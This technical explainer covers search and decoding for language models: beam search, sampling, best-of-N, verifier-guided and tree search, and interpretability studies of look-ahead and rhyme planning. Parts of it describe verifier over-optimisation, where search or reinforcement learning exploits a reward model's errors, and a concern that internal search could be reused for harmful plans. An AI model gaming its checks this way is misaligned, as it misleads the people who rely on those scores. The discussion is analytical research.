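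*SimGR* (2026) and *Beyond Semantic IDs* (Sun, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) object that a finite beam makes some products unreachable, because no later stage can recommend a product the beam has dropped. This is true for a given user, model and beam width, though a wider beam can bring the product back. But the effect appears to be small, at least in a small catalogue. *Beyond Semantic IDs* compared beam search with two methods that score every item directly, using a dataset of ratings for 3,416 films. The user's next film was in the top 100 for 66.7% of users with beam search, and for 67.3% and 66.4% with the other two methods. For the least popular quarter of the films, all three methods succeeded only about 25% of the time.

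Beam search also doesn't indicate whether its list is correct. Chaudhari (2026), in *Speculative Decoding for Semantic-ID-Based Generative Recommendations*, found that the median request needed a beam width of 2 to find the most probable product, but a width of 100 to get the top 50 exactly right. When Chaudhari flattened the model's distributions, the width needed for a correct top ten grew more than tenfold.

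Chaudhari's alternative starts with a draft list, such as the products the model ranked highest before the user's latest action, and scores the whole list in one run. A product can't be more probable than the beginning of its code. If every unexplored beginning is less probable than the last product on the list, the list must be correct. Otherwise, the program explores further. Stahlberg and Byrne used the same bound to find the most probable translation. With a draft of 500 products and no limit on memory, Chaudhari's method took 1.7 runs on average, while beam search always took four.

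### Predicting all the tokens at once

Shopify compared beam search with a faster method that predicts all three tokens of a code in a single run, so each prediction ignores the tokens chosen for the other positions. In the toy model, this method would give C a probability of 0.25 as the first token and y a probability of 0.51 as the second, so Cy would score 0.25 × 0.51, or about 0.13. Ay would score 0.40 × 0.51, or about 0.20, although its true probability is only 0.12. Cy, the mode, would rank fifth among the six valid texts.

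Kangaspunta and colleagues scored each method on relevance, judged mainly by a language model, and on what share of the products bought after a search appeared in the method's top ten.

| Method | Beam width | Relevance | Purchases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 100 | 0.308 | 0.325 |
| All tokens at once | 100 | 0.280 | 0.284 |
| All tokens at once | 250 | 0.281 | 0.284 |
| All tokens at once, then a ranking model | 250 | 0.337 | 0.345 |

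Widening the beam barely improved the parallel method's results, as one would expect if the problem lay in the probabilities themselves. Adding a separate model to rescore the 250 candidates more than made up the difference. The comparison didn't pair this ranking model with one-token-at-a-time decoding, so it doesn't show which method supplies better candidates. Parallel prediction roughly halved the median response time. Shopify uses it with the ranking model for search, but still generates one token at a time for recommendations. Chaudhari cites a 2026 comparison by Oh and colleagues with a similar trade-off, in which beam search gave better rankings and parallel prediction handled more requests.

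### What wide beams cost to serve

A recommendation system usually has between 10 and 100 milliseconds to respond. Wide beams make this limit hard to meet because, as *Separating Thinking from Spelling for Efficient Generative Recommendation* (2026) explains, the model has to attend to the customer's whole history for every partial code in the beam at each step after the first.

The standard serving program, vLLM, is slow at wide beam search. In Huawei's tests for *Optimize the Cob, Then the Kernel*, a 1.7-billion-parameter model read a 1,024-token history and searched with a beam width of 512. The first token took 37 milliseconds and the other two took 1,952. The later tokens were slow because vLLM reread the same history for each partial code and returned control to the CPU after every step.

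Huawei's engineers instead stored the history once and placed all the partial codes after it in a single sequence, with a mask to keep them from affecting one another. They also ran all three steps without interruption and computed scores only for the 8,192 tokens that can occur in a code, out of a vocabulary of 176,384. The total time fell from 1,989 to 79 milliseconds. Increasing the beam width from 128 to 512 now added only 20 milliseconds. A model with 8 billion parameters still took 246 milliseconds, well over the usual limit.

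Narrowing the beam can also save less time than expected, because much of the running time is fixed. Yao and Zhu's redistributed beam extended about half as many partial codes as a beam of width 100 and returned exactly the same top ten for 77,373 users, but it ran only about 6% faster.

### Testing what a model could write

Beam search can also help measure what a model has memorised from its training data. No search is needed to calculate the probability that a model will reproduce a passage exactly, because the chain rule gives it directly. Near-verbatim copies are harder to count because there are so many possible variants. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has about 500,000 variants that differ from it in a single token.

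Greedy decoding produces one text, so it shows only whether that text is a near-copy of a given passage. Sampling can estimate how often the model produces near-copies, but if only one text in 10,000 is a near-copy, a good estimate takes many tens of thousands of samples. A beam search that keeps only partial texts close to the original passage can collect the most probable near-copies, and the sum of their probabilities is a minimum for how often the model would produce one. If the exact passage has a probability of 1% and the search finds three variants at 0.5% each, the rate is at least 2.5%. Search is useful here whether or not more probable text is better, because the tester wants to know the probability itself.

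*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) used beam search in a similar way to test language models after removing some of their parameters. With greedy decoding, the reduced models gave 560 wrong answers. The right answer appeared among five beam search results in 20.2% of these cases, and among ten random samples, twice as many attempts, in 30.2%. Removing parameters had often made the right answer less probable without eliminating it as a possible output. The test required knowing the right answer in advance, so these figures don't measure how often beam search would have chosen it.

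### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Another way to favour probable text is to keep sampling, but make the most probable texts more frequent than they are under the model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did this for mathematics, programming and science questions. They drew each complete text $y$ with a probability proportional to

$$P(y \mid x)^{\alpha}, \quad \alpha > 1.$$

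Lowering the temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but it rescales them at every token instead of once for the whole text. In the toy model, the two procedures give different results even when both use a power of 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5.

| Text | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Whole texts, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax | 20% | 31% | 21% |
| Ay | 12% | 11% | 8% |
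| Az | 8% | 5% | 3% |
| Bx | 21% | 25% | 24% |
| By | 14% | 11% | 10% |
| Cy | 25% | 18% | 33% |

Low temperature makes Cy rarer because C is less probable than A and B, so its probability is reduced regardless of what follows. Sharpening whole texts makes Cy the most frequent result because it favours openings with one strong continuation over those that split their probability among several weaker ones. In reasoning, this could favour a less obvious first step that leads to a sound solution. As $\alpha$ grows, sharpening whole texts converges on the mode, not on the greedy text.

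Sampling from the sharpened distribution directly would require adding up a score for every possible text. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only compares two texts at a time. The program picks a random position in its current text, has the model rewrite everything from there on, and then decides whether to keep the new version. In the simplest case, where the model rewrites the whole text by plain sampling, the probability of replacing $y$ with $y'$ is

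$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{P(y' \mid x)}{P(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha - 1}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the program always accepts a change from Ax (0.20) to Cy (0.25), but accepts a change from Cy to Az (0.08) 32% of the time. Over many rounds, the texts appear at the intended rates. Karan and Du used $\alpha = 4$ and built each answer in blocks of 192 tokens, attempting ten rewrites after each block.

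On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved about 50% of problems with plain sampling, 69% at low temperature and 75% with the new method, which sharpens whole texts. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems brought it to about 79%. On programming tasks, the new method scored about 57%, compared with 51% at low temperature and 54% for the model trained on mathematics. Most of the improvement over plain sampling came from low temperature, and the new method scored about 6 percentage points higher than low temperature alone on each test.

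The method requires a lot of computation because each attempted rewrite regenerates, on average, half of the text written so far. With $N$ attempts per block of $B$ tokens, an answer of $T$ tokens requires generating about $NT^2/4B$ tokens. For the average MATH-500 answer of 679 tokens, that is about nine times as many tokens as plain sampling generates. For a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens, the same settings would require about 130 times as many.

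By contrast, Dalal and colleagues searched for reasoning steps with low surprisal, and this failed to improve accuracy. Their search always kept the best-scoring candidates and compared average surprisal per token, while Karan and Du used some randomness and compared the probabilities of whole texts. The studies also used different models, so they don't show which of these differences matters most.

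## What changes when candidates are scored by a check on the answer?

Beam search can rank texts by a score other than their probability. Suppose the toy model is answering a question whose only right answer is By. Greedy decoding returns Ax, beam search with $k = 2$ returns Bx, and exact search returns the mode, Cy, so even a more thorough search for probable text doesn't find the answer. Suppose instead that we score each partial text by the chance that it ends in a right answer if the model completes it by sampling. A and C then score 0 and B scores 0.4, so beam search keeps B and finds By, even with $k = 1$.

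Getting such a score is difficult. A verifier is a program or model that scores the correctness of an answer or a step towards one. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) distinguishes outcome reward models, which give one score to a complete solution, from process reward models, which score each intermediate step. Both are trained models and make mistakes. For a few tasks, such as arithmetic puzzles and formal proofs, an ordinary program can check the answer without error.

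Dalal and colleagues found that the same search over reasoning steps helped when a trained verifier scored the candidates, but not when they were scored by surprisal. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested beam search by probability on eight newer open models, using contest mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B dropped sharply at beam widths above 2, and no group of models gained from a wider beam.

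### Best-of-N and majority voting

Best-of-N selection samples $N$ complete answers independently, scores each with a verifier, and returns the one with the highest score. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 0.2$, the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts is right is 97%, but the verifier still has to recognise the right answer. Suppose it approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the program returns an approved answer at random, or any answer if none are approved.

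| Attempts | At least one is right | The returned answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 49% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 69% |

The last column levels off because 26% of all attempts pass the check, made up of 18% that are right and 8% that are wrong. An answer that passes is therefore right 69% of the time (18/26), however many passing answers there are to choose from.

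The formula also assumes that all questions are equally hard. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, gives an average success rate of 79.8% per attempt on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest. If the model had that chance on every problem, 64 attempts would practically always include a right answer, but they did so for only 27 of the 30 problems, or 90%. More attempts help most on problems the model sometimes solves, and help little on those it almost never solves.

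Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, needs no verifier. The program samples $N$ solutions, extracts the final answer from each, and returns the most common one. DeepSeek-R1 got 86.7% this way, one problem short of the 27. The right answer wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even if it gets less than half of the total. But if 20% of attempts give the right answer and 30% give the same wrong answer, taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

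A verifier can correct such a vote. If only the attempts it approves count, and it has the same error rates as before, the right answer gets votes from 18% of all attempts and the popular mistake from 3%. This fails if the verifier consistently approves that mistake. A common variant adds up the verifier's scores for all the solutions that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

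Two correct programs rarely match word for word, so voting on code requires some other test of agreement. In *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate inputs automatically, run every candidate program on them, and sort the programs into two groups by how they behave. They then return the most central program in the larger group. The candidates come from beam search, sampling and rewording the prompt. Beam search's probabilities help produce candidates but aren't used to choose between them.

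### Searching over reasoning steps

Best-of-N finishes every attempt, including those that went wrong in the first line. With a process reward model, a program can abandon bad attempts early. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, used this procedure:

1. Sample $N$ candidates for the first step of the solution.
2. Score each candidate with the process reward model.
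3. Keep the best $N/M$ and drop the rest.
4. Sample $M$ possible next steps for each survivor, which makes $N$ candidates again, and return to step 2.

The search stops when the solutions are complete or after 40 rounds, and a weighted vote then chooses the answer. With $N = 16$ and $M = 4$, it samples and prunes just like the step-level beam search of width 4 that Dalal and colleagues ran. (Snell and colleagues call $M$ the "beam width".) *ReProbe* (2025) notes that this method is also called tree of thoughts with breadth-first search.

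Human labellers usually mark whether a step is correct. Snell and colleagues instead sampled completions from each step and trained the verifier to predict how often they reached the right answer, like the 0.4 for B in the toy model. A true but useless statement can count as correct to a labeller and still get a low score from this verifier. The team had first tried a public set of human labels, but even best-of-N could exploit a verifier trained on it. They suspected this was because the labelled solutions came from GPT-4, while their own model was Google's PaLM 2.

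Lookahead search is meant to make the scores more accurate. Before scoring a candidate step, it continues the solution for a few more steps with greedy decoding and scores the result instead. With three steps of lookahead, each candidate takes about four times as much compute.

Monte Carlo tree search distributes its effort unevenly and can return to branches it has neglected. It builds a tree of partial solutions by repeating four operations. Starting from the question, it walks down the tree, choosing a branch at each point. It adds a new step where the walk ends. It estimates the value of the new partial solution, either with a trained value model or by completing the solution and checking the answer. Finally, it updates the average value of every branch along the path. A standard rule for the walk picks the branch with the highest

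$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_{\text{parent}}}{n}},$$

where $Q$ is the branch's average value so far, $n$ is the number of visits to it, $n_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of visits to the point where it begins, and $c$ sets the weight of exploration. Suppose that after 20 visits, one branch has an average value of 0.6 from 15 visits and another has 0.5 from 5. With $c = 0.5$, they score about 0.82 and 0.89, so the search tries the second branch next, although it looks worse so far. Beam search would never return to a branch it had dropped.

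### Tree of Thoughts

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reported the first widely known results. It used GPT-4 to propose steps and, with a different prompt, to judge them, rather than training a verifier. The main test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

Each step combines two of the remaining numbers, so a solution takes three steps. GPT-4 proposed steps and judged each one three times on whether it could still lead to 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The search kept the best five partial solutions after each step. Yao and colleagues used 100 relatively hard puzzles.

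| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Majority vote over 100 chains of thought | 9.0% |
| Best of 100 direct answers, with a perfect check | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains of thought, with a perfect check | 49% |
| Tree search, keeping one partial solution | 45% |
| Tree search, keeping five | 74% |

About 60% of the chains of thought had already failed after the first equation, which explains why checking that early helps. The search also did better than 100 complete attempts with a perfect check, while generating about 5,500 tokens per puzzle compared with 6,700 for the 100 chains. Its reported price was nonetheless higher, at $0.74 against $0.47. These figures are inconsistent, because 5,500 tokens would have cost about $0.38 at the prices paid for the other methods.

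Proposing good steps mattered more than judging them. The success rate fell from 74% to 64% when the weaker GPT-3.5 judged steps proposed by GPT-4, and to 31% when GPT-4 judged steps proposed by GPT-3.5.

On small crosswords, Yao and colleagues used depth-first search, which follows one partial solution until GPT-4 judges it hopeless and then backtracks. The search got 60% of words right, but only 20% without backtracking. GPT-4 sometimes rejected a correct grid because it didn't recognise an obsolete word such as "agend". Without pruning by GPT-4, the search got fewer words right overall but found full solutions to three puzzles that the pruned search had missed.

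The Game of 24 suits tree search unusually well, because the steps are short and a bad one is often easy to spot. On 100 school mathematics problems, a simple tree search raised GPT-4's score only from 86% with a chain of thought to 90%. GPT-4 was also not a reasoning model, so the gains may not carry over to models that check and revise their own work.

### When step-level search beats best-of-N

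Snell and colleagues compared the methods on 500 competition mathematics problems with budgets of up to 256 solutions. Step-level beam search was clearly better than best-of-N with small budgets, but its advantage shrank with larger ones, where it often did worse. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods for the same amount of computation.

The results also depended on how hard the problems were. Snell and colleagues sampled 2,048 answers to each problem and divided the problems into five equal groups by how often the model was right. In the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. In the third and fourth groups, beam search was consistently better, because right answers were rare and checking each step steered the model towards them. In the hardest group, no method made much progress.

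Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty roughly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. But this doesn't count the 2,048 samples needed to estimate a problem's difficulty, so nobody could have achieved that saving at the time. The result shows how much computation could be saved if estimating difficulty took very little.

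Step-level search can also make up for a smaller model. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) found that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, guided by a process reward model, was about as accurate as the 32-billion-parameter version on three mathematics datasets.

### How a stronger search exploits the verifier

In the earlier table, a verifier with random errors stopped best-of-N from improving but didn't make it worse. A verifier that scores some wrong answers above the right ones does more damage. Suppose 20% of attempts are right and score 0.9, while 1% contain a mistake that the verifier happens to score at 1.0. The other 79% score lower. Best-of-N returns a right answer only if the sample includes at least one right attempt and none of the overrated ones, which has probability

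$$0.99^N - 0.79^N.$$

Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of being right and a 1% chance of being overrated, meaning it is wrong but scores higher than any right attempt. All other wrong attempts score lower than the right ones. Picking the attempt with the highest score then gives a right answer 57% of the time with 4 attempts and 83% with 16, but 53% with 64 and only 8% with 256, because an overrated attempt becomes more likely to appear. Researchers call this over-optimisation. A weighted vote, which adds up the scores of attempts that give the same answer, would be much more reliable here, because there are on average 20 right attempts for every overrated one.

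Step-level search reaches the same point sooner because it selects for high scores in every round. With 16 candidates per round, it scores 160 partial solutions in ten rounds, and each round builds on the highest-scoring ones from the round before.

Snell and colleagues found signs of over-optimisation in their transcripts. Some high-scoring solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. These look much like the loops and overly short texts that come from searching for high probability, even though a verifier was now scoring the candidates. Over-optimisation would also explain why beam search lost accuracy on easy problems, where most candidates were already good and further selection mainly favoured those the verifier overrated.

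One suggested explanation is that lookahead search did worst because it is the strongest optimiser of the three methods. But it also spends part of its budget looking ahead, so it compares fewer candidates, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Using the verifier only at the end

A program can avoid scoring individual steps by running beam search on probability and using a verifier only to choose among the finished texts. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies when this beats best-of-N. The advantage can be large for long answers. If each of 100 tokens has a 0.9 probability of being right, a complete sample is right about once in 38,000 attempts. A beam search that never drops the right beginning needs far fewer runs of the model.

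If a program can't see the model's probabilities, it can estimate them by drawing $N$ samples from each partial text. By chance, some very rare tokens get estimates that are too high, and partial texts containing them can permanently push the correct one out of the beam. When the right token has probability $1/C$ at every step, ordinary beam search in some cases loses the right answer at least half the time unless $N$ exceeds $C^2/16$, which is about 156 samples for a probability of 2%. Discarding tokens whose estimated probability falls below a threshold reduces the number of samples needed from roughly $C^2$ to roughly $C$.

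This second result depends on a strong condition. At every length, the beginning of the right answer must be more probable than any other text of that length, by a margin that grows with length. A program with the exact probabilities would then find the right answer by greedy decoding, without a beam or a verifier. In the toy model, the condition rules out every answer that doesn't start with A. The guarantee therefore applies when search makes up for noisy probability estimates, but not when the right answer begins with an unlikely step. He, Cheng and colleagues also proved that a condition of this kind is necessary, since without one a beam of width 1 can lose the right answer at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

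### Why DeepSeek dropped step scores and tree search

*DeepSeek-R1* describes two unsuccessful attempts from early in the model's development. The first used process reward models, which score each step of a solution. In general reasoning, it is hard to say where one step ends. Judging whether a step is right is also hard, because automatic labels can be unreliable and human labelling doesn't scale. When a trained verifier supplies the reward during reinforcement learning, the model learns to exploit it, so the developers have to keep retraining the verifier. They thought step scores can help rank finished answers or guide a search, but judged the benefit too small to justify the added computation in large-scale training.

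The second attempt used Monte Carlo tree search, inspired by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. A value model guided every step of the search for answers, and the developers then trained the language model and the value model on the results and repeated the process. Text has vastly more possible continuations than chess has moves, so they capped the number of branches at each point, which could leave the search stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a value model good enough for each round to improve on the last.

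The developers wrote that tree search can improve answers when a good value model already exists, and that their failure doesn't show these methods can't produce effective reasoning models, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that tree search doesn't work for language models. *DeepSearch* (2025) later built Monte Carlo tree search into the reinforcement learning of a small model. It extended the most promising point anywhere in the tree, instead of always starting at the question and working down. It also trained on failed solutions, and picking the ones the model was most confident about raised average scores by 0.86 points over picking them at random.

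DeepSeek-R1 writes a single long chain of thought. Its developers used checks mainly in training, where simple programs checked its final answers to mathematics problems against known solutions and ran its code against tests. The model was rewarded for passing these checks, and it learned to verify its steps and try other approaches within the chain. On a set of 2024 contest problems, it wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also class OpenAI's o1 and o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro as reasoning models. Products built on these models could still use voting or search.

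### Search with long chains of thought

Wang, Zhou and colleagues scored the text with a value model after every 4,096 tokens, so they didn't have to define a step. To train the model, they cut solutions to about 45,000 mathematics problems at random points and had a small reasoning model finish them. The value model learned to predict whether the finished solution would be right. Running it added less than 1% to the computation needed for generation.

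Their search samples two continuations of each partial solution and keeps the higher-scoring half of all candidates. It chooses the final answer by a weighted vote, which worked much better than returning the single highest-scoring solution. They tested it on 120 problems from four school mathematics contests, using models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In each row of the table, all the methods except the single attempt generate about the same amount of text.

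| Model | Budget (solutions) | One attempt | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 256 | 19.4% | 39.7% | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| 7 billion | 128 | – | 50.5% | – | 56.4% |
| 14 billion | 64 | – | 59.6% | – | 61.0% |

For the smallest model, most of the improvement came from making many attempts and voting, which added 20 points. Weighting the votes by the verifier's scores added 3.5 points, and searching added another 2.5. With two older process reward models in place of the value model, searching added only 0.4 points to the weighted vote. Search also did worse than voting in some cases, which the averages don't show. On one of the four contests, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 67.0% with a majority vote and 59.6% with search.

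Search adds so little partly because its candidates resemble one another. Solutions that share a beginning also share its mistakes, while independent attempts can fail in different ways. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) attributes the modest gains from beam search in its tests of models reading long documents to this similarity and to imperfect ranking of the candidates. Every method in those tests had the same budget of 8,192 extra tokens. Wang, Zhou and colleagues reduced the problem of similar candidates at larger budgets by running several smaller searches in parallel and pooling the results.

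### One long chain or many attempts?

On problems that need many dependent steps, one long chain of thought can succeed where a vote among many short ones fails. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) showed that the long chain has an exponential advantage on some problems about whether points in a network are connected. A chain too short to follow the path can do little better than guess, and combining many guesses helps little. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a similar pattern in a task that requires carrying out many simple steps in order. Given the same number of tokens, the language model Gemma 3 did much better with a chain of thought than with a majority vote over direct answers.

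*DeepSeek-R1* reports that on the 2024 contest problems, voting over 16 answers from GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, used more tokens than a single chain of thought from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o solved 24.7% of the problems with one attempt and hardly more with voting, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8%. Because this compares two different models, it is weaker evidence about the methods than the Gemma experiment.

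Once a chain of reasoning is long enough, starting a new one tends to help more than extending it. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) gave three small reasoning models a budget of 16,000 tokens per problem. Splitting the budget among independent chains gave about 22% higher accuracy than repeatedly prompting the model to extend a single chain. Extending the chain could even make the model's answers worse.

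*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared solutions that a model wrote independently with solutions it wrote in sequence, seeing its earlier work each time. The independent solutions did better in both mathematics and programming. The gap remained when a vote or tests also chose among the sequential answers, so selection wasn't the main cause. The longer prompt wasn't the main cause either, because adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash between 61% and 63%.

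The most likely cause of the gap was a lack of exploration. Later answers stayed close to earlier ones, and in one programming problem Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same failed program three times. Some of the gap may also reflect less thinking, because the comparison matched the number of solutions but not the amount of computation. With several earlier answers in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash generated fewer than 2,000 thinking tokens on average.

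Training can reverse the result. Snell and colleagues trained a model to revise its own wrong answers, and its revisions did slightly better than the same number of independent attempts. Revision alone worked best on easy problems, while hard ones needed a mix of revisions and fresh starts. A vote or a verifier still had to choose the final answer, because the model changed about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones.

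The best way to vote also depends on the model. Agarwal and colleagues divided each model's solutions into shorter and longer ones. On easy problems, 95% of DeepSeek-R1's shorter solutions were correct, compared with 72% of its longer ones, so voting among the first few solutions to finish saves time and can improve accuracy. On hard problems, 22% of Qwen3-32B's shorter solutions were correct, compared with 45% of its longer ones, so the same rule would discard the solutions more likely to be correct.

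### Formal proofs

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. With such a check, best-of-N succeeds with the full probability $1 - (1-p)^N$, and a stronger search can't find an invalid proof that passes, barring a bug in the checker. The main risk is that someone has translated the problem into the formal language incorrectly, in which case the search may find a valid proof of the wrong claim.

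Tests of computer programs offer less protection. Gu and colleagues point out that a program can pass all the public tests for a task and still fail the hidden ones.

A model can write a whole proof and submit it, or submit one step at a time and let a tree search choose what to extend. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8. The chance that a whole proof is correct is $0.8^{20}$, or 1.2%, so the model needs about 87 attempts on average, or 1,735 steps. If the checker rejects every wrong step at once, the model only has to retry that step, and the proof takes about 25 steps on average.

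Splitting the proof into smaller results, called lemmas, gives some of the same advantage without searching over single steps. With four lemmas of five steps each, an attempt at one lemma succeeds 33% of the time, and the whole proof takes about 61 steps. The model must first state useful lemmas.

The example overstates the benefit of step-by-step search, because a proof assistant rejects only invalid steps, and a valid step can still lead nowhere. If half of the model's wrong steps are valid but useless, a run that retries only the rejected steps succeeds about 9% of the time, and finding a proof takes roughly 230 steps. To abandon useless branches sooner, the search needs an estimate of which partial proofs are promising, and that estimate can be as unreliable as any process reward model. With a proof assistant, though, errors in the estimate can't make the search accept a false proof,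 although they can waste time or make it miss a real one.

Writing whole proofs has advantages not counted in the arithmetic. The model can plan the whole argument in a chain of thought before it starts, the attempts can run in parallel, and the checker runs only once per attempt. If the checker rejects a proof, its error messages can guide the next attempt.

Whether search helps also depends on the task in puzzles whose answers can be checked exactly. In the Game of 24, searching step by step solved 74% of puzzles, while taking the best of 100 complete attempts solved 49%. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin and Alvarez-Melis (2025) compared best-of-N with models trained to backtrack within a single chain, using equal computation for both. Backtracking did better on Sudoku but worse on CountDown, a number puzzle similar to the Game of 24. They attributed the worse results partly to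 training on fixed examples of search, which can limit a model to an inefficient strategy, and partly to having to write out every step, which can make a model less likely to work some steps out internally.

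## Does a model that writes one token at a time look ahead?

Greedy decoding and sampling choose one token at a time, using only the language model's next-token distribution, and never revise a choice. But the network that computes that distribution can use anything that makes the distribution more accurate, including a forecast of later words.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Suppose a text reads "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word is probably "a" or "an", and the right choice depends on the word after it. If that word is "accountant" with probability 0.6, "bookkeeper" with 0.3 and "auditor" with 0.1, the right probability for "an" is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. A perfect predictor would already assign this probability and gain nothing from further search, but a real network has to compute it. A network that relied on how often each article appears overall would nearly always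 choose "a".

Next-token training rewards forecasting "accountant" here because the forecast helps the model predict "an". It doesn't reward choosing a less probable token now to get a better text later.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences of this kind. When the right article was "a", every model chose it more than 80% of the time. When it was "an", only the largest model did that well, and the two smallest always chose "a".

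To see how the models chose between "a" and "an", the researchers used transcoders, auxiliary networks that represent a model's internal activity as a set of features, each ideally responding to a single concept. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article and raised the probability of "an", partly by activating other features that promote articles. Switching off the features for the coming word made correct uses of "an" less likely. Multiplying their activity by five made "an" much more likely in cases where a model had failed. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", which the models favoured anyway.

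A network might instead store "an accountant" as a single phrase, in which case choosing "an" would involve no look-ahead. Hanna and Ameisen address this with sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which a stored phrase is much less likely to explain. The verb should be "is" because the number 1 follows it. Some smaller models could work out the number but still chose "are", so they failed to use it in time.

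Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. In each model's numerical representation of words, they found a single direction that separates words starting with a vowel sound from those starting with a consonant sound, even for exceptions such as "hour" and "university". This direction also controlled whether the model wrote "a" or "an" before made-up words, so the models hadn't just memorised which article goes with which noun.

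They then trained a simple formula to read the coming noun from the network's state before the article. The right noun was among its top five guesses about 90% of the time. Changing only the sound of the forecast noun switched the article in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. These figures come from examples where the model had predicted both the article and the next word correctly. They show how a successful forecast works, but small models may still often fail to make one.

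### An internal beam or longer concepts?

The 2020 LessWrong post that proposed an internal beam search argued that a network could learn one fairly easily, because beam search needs relatively few sequential steps and a network has a fixed number of layers to compute each token. The post's author worried that a network with a general search procedure might reuse it for other purposes, such as making harmful plans.

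Another participant agreed that look-ahead must be very common, citing the choice between "a" and "an", but doubted that it worked like beam search. They suggested that the network represents things that extend over many tokens, such as an idiom it is halfway through or the idea a sentence conveys, and chooses a word that fits. The original poster replied that learned shortcuts of this kind would be less worrying because they are harder to reuse elsewhere.

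The two proposals imply different activity inside the network. An internal beam would hold several partial continuations, extend each and compare the results. With a concept that spans many tokens, the network could settle where a phrase is going without working out the words in between. The features for "accountant" look more like the second, but they represent only the word right after the article. Rhyming verse tests whether a model looks further ahead.

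### Rhymes chosen before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They gave it the first line of a couplet, about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it". With greedy decoding, the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only at the end of the line. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like" by activating features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the middle of the line and ended it with "habit".

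Researchers could also insert a word that didn't rhyme. Activating a feature for "green" at the newline made the model end the line with "green", while the same change at any other token had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the inserted word 70% of the time.

Having two candidates at once is different from running a beam search of width 2. Beam search keeps the beginnings of texts and extends them from left to right, whereas these candidates were endings, and the model wrote the line to lead up to one of them. The network also may not have compared two complete lines. The rhyme with "grab it" alone could have activated both words.

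Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, either their tools missed the features or the model didn't plan. They chose the published examples from their successes, and their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The insertion experiment shows that the model can write towards a given ending, but not how often it chooses one in advance.

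### How many models plan a rhyme?

A model can rhyme without planning. To find a rhyme for "fright", it can look back at that word when it nears the end of the next line. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested this on 14 open models, using pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the model's internal state at one token from the "fear" version into the "fright" version and checked whether the model rhymed with "fear". The table gives the share of couplets that switched to the new rhyme.

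| Model | State copied at the first line's last word | State copied at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

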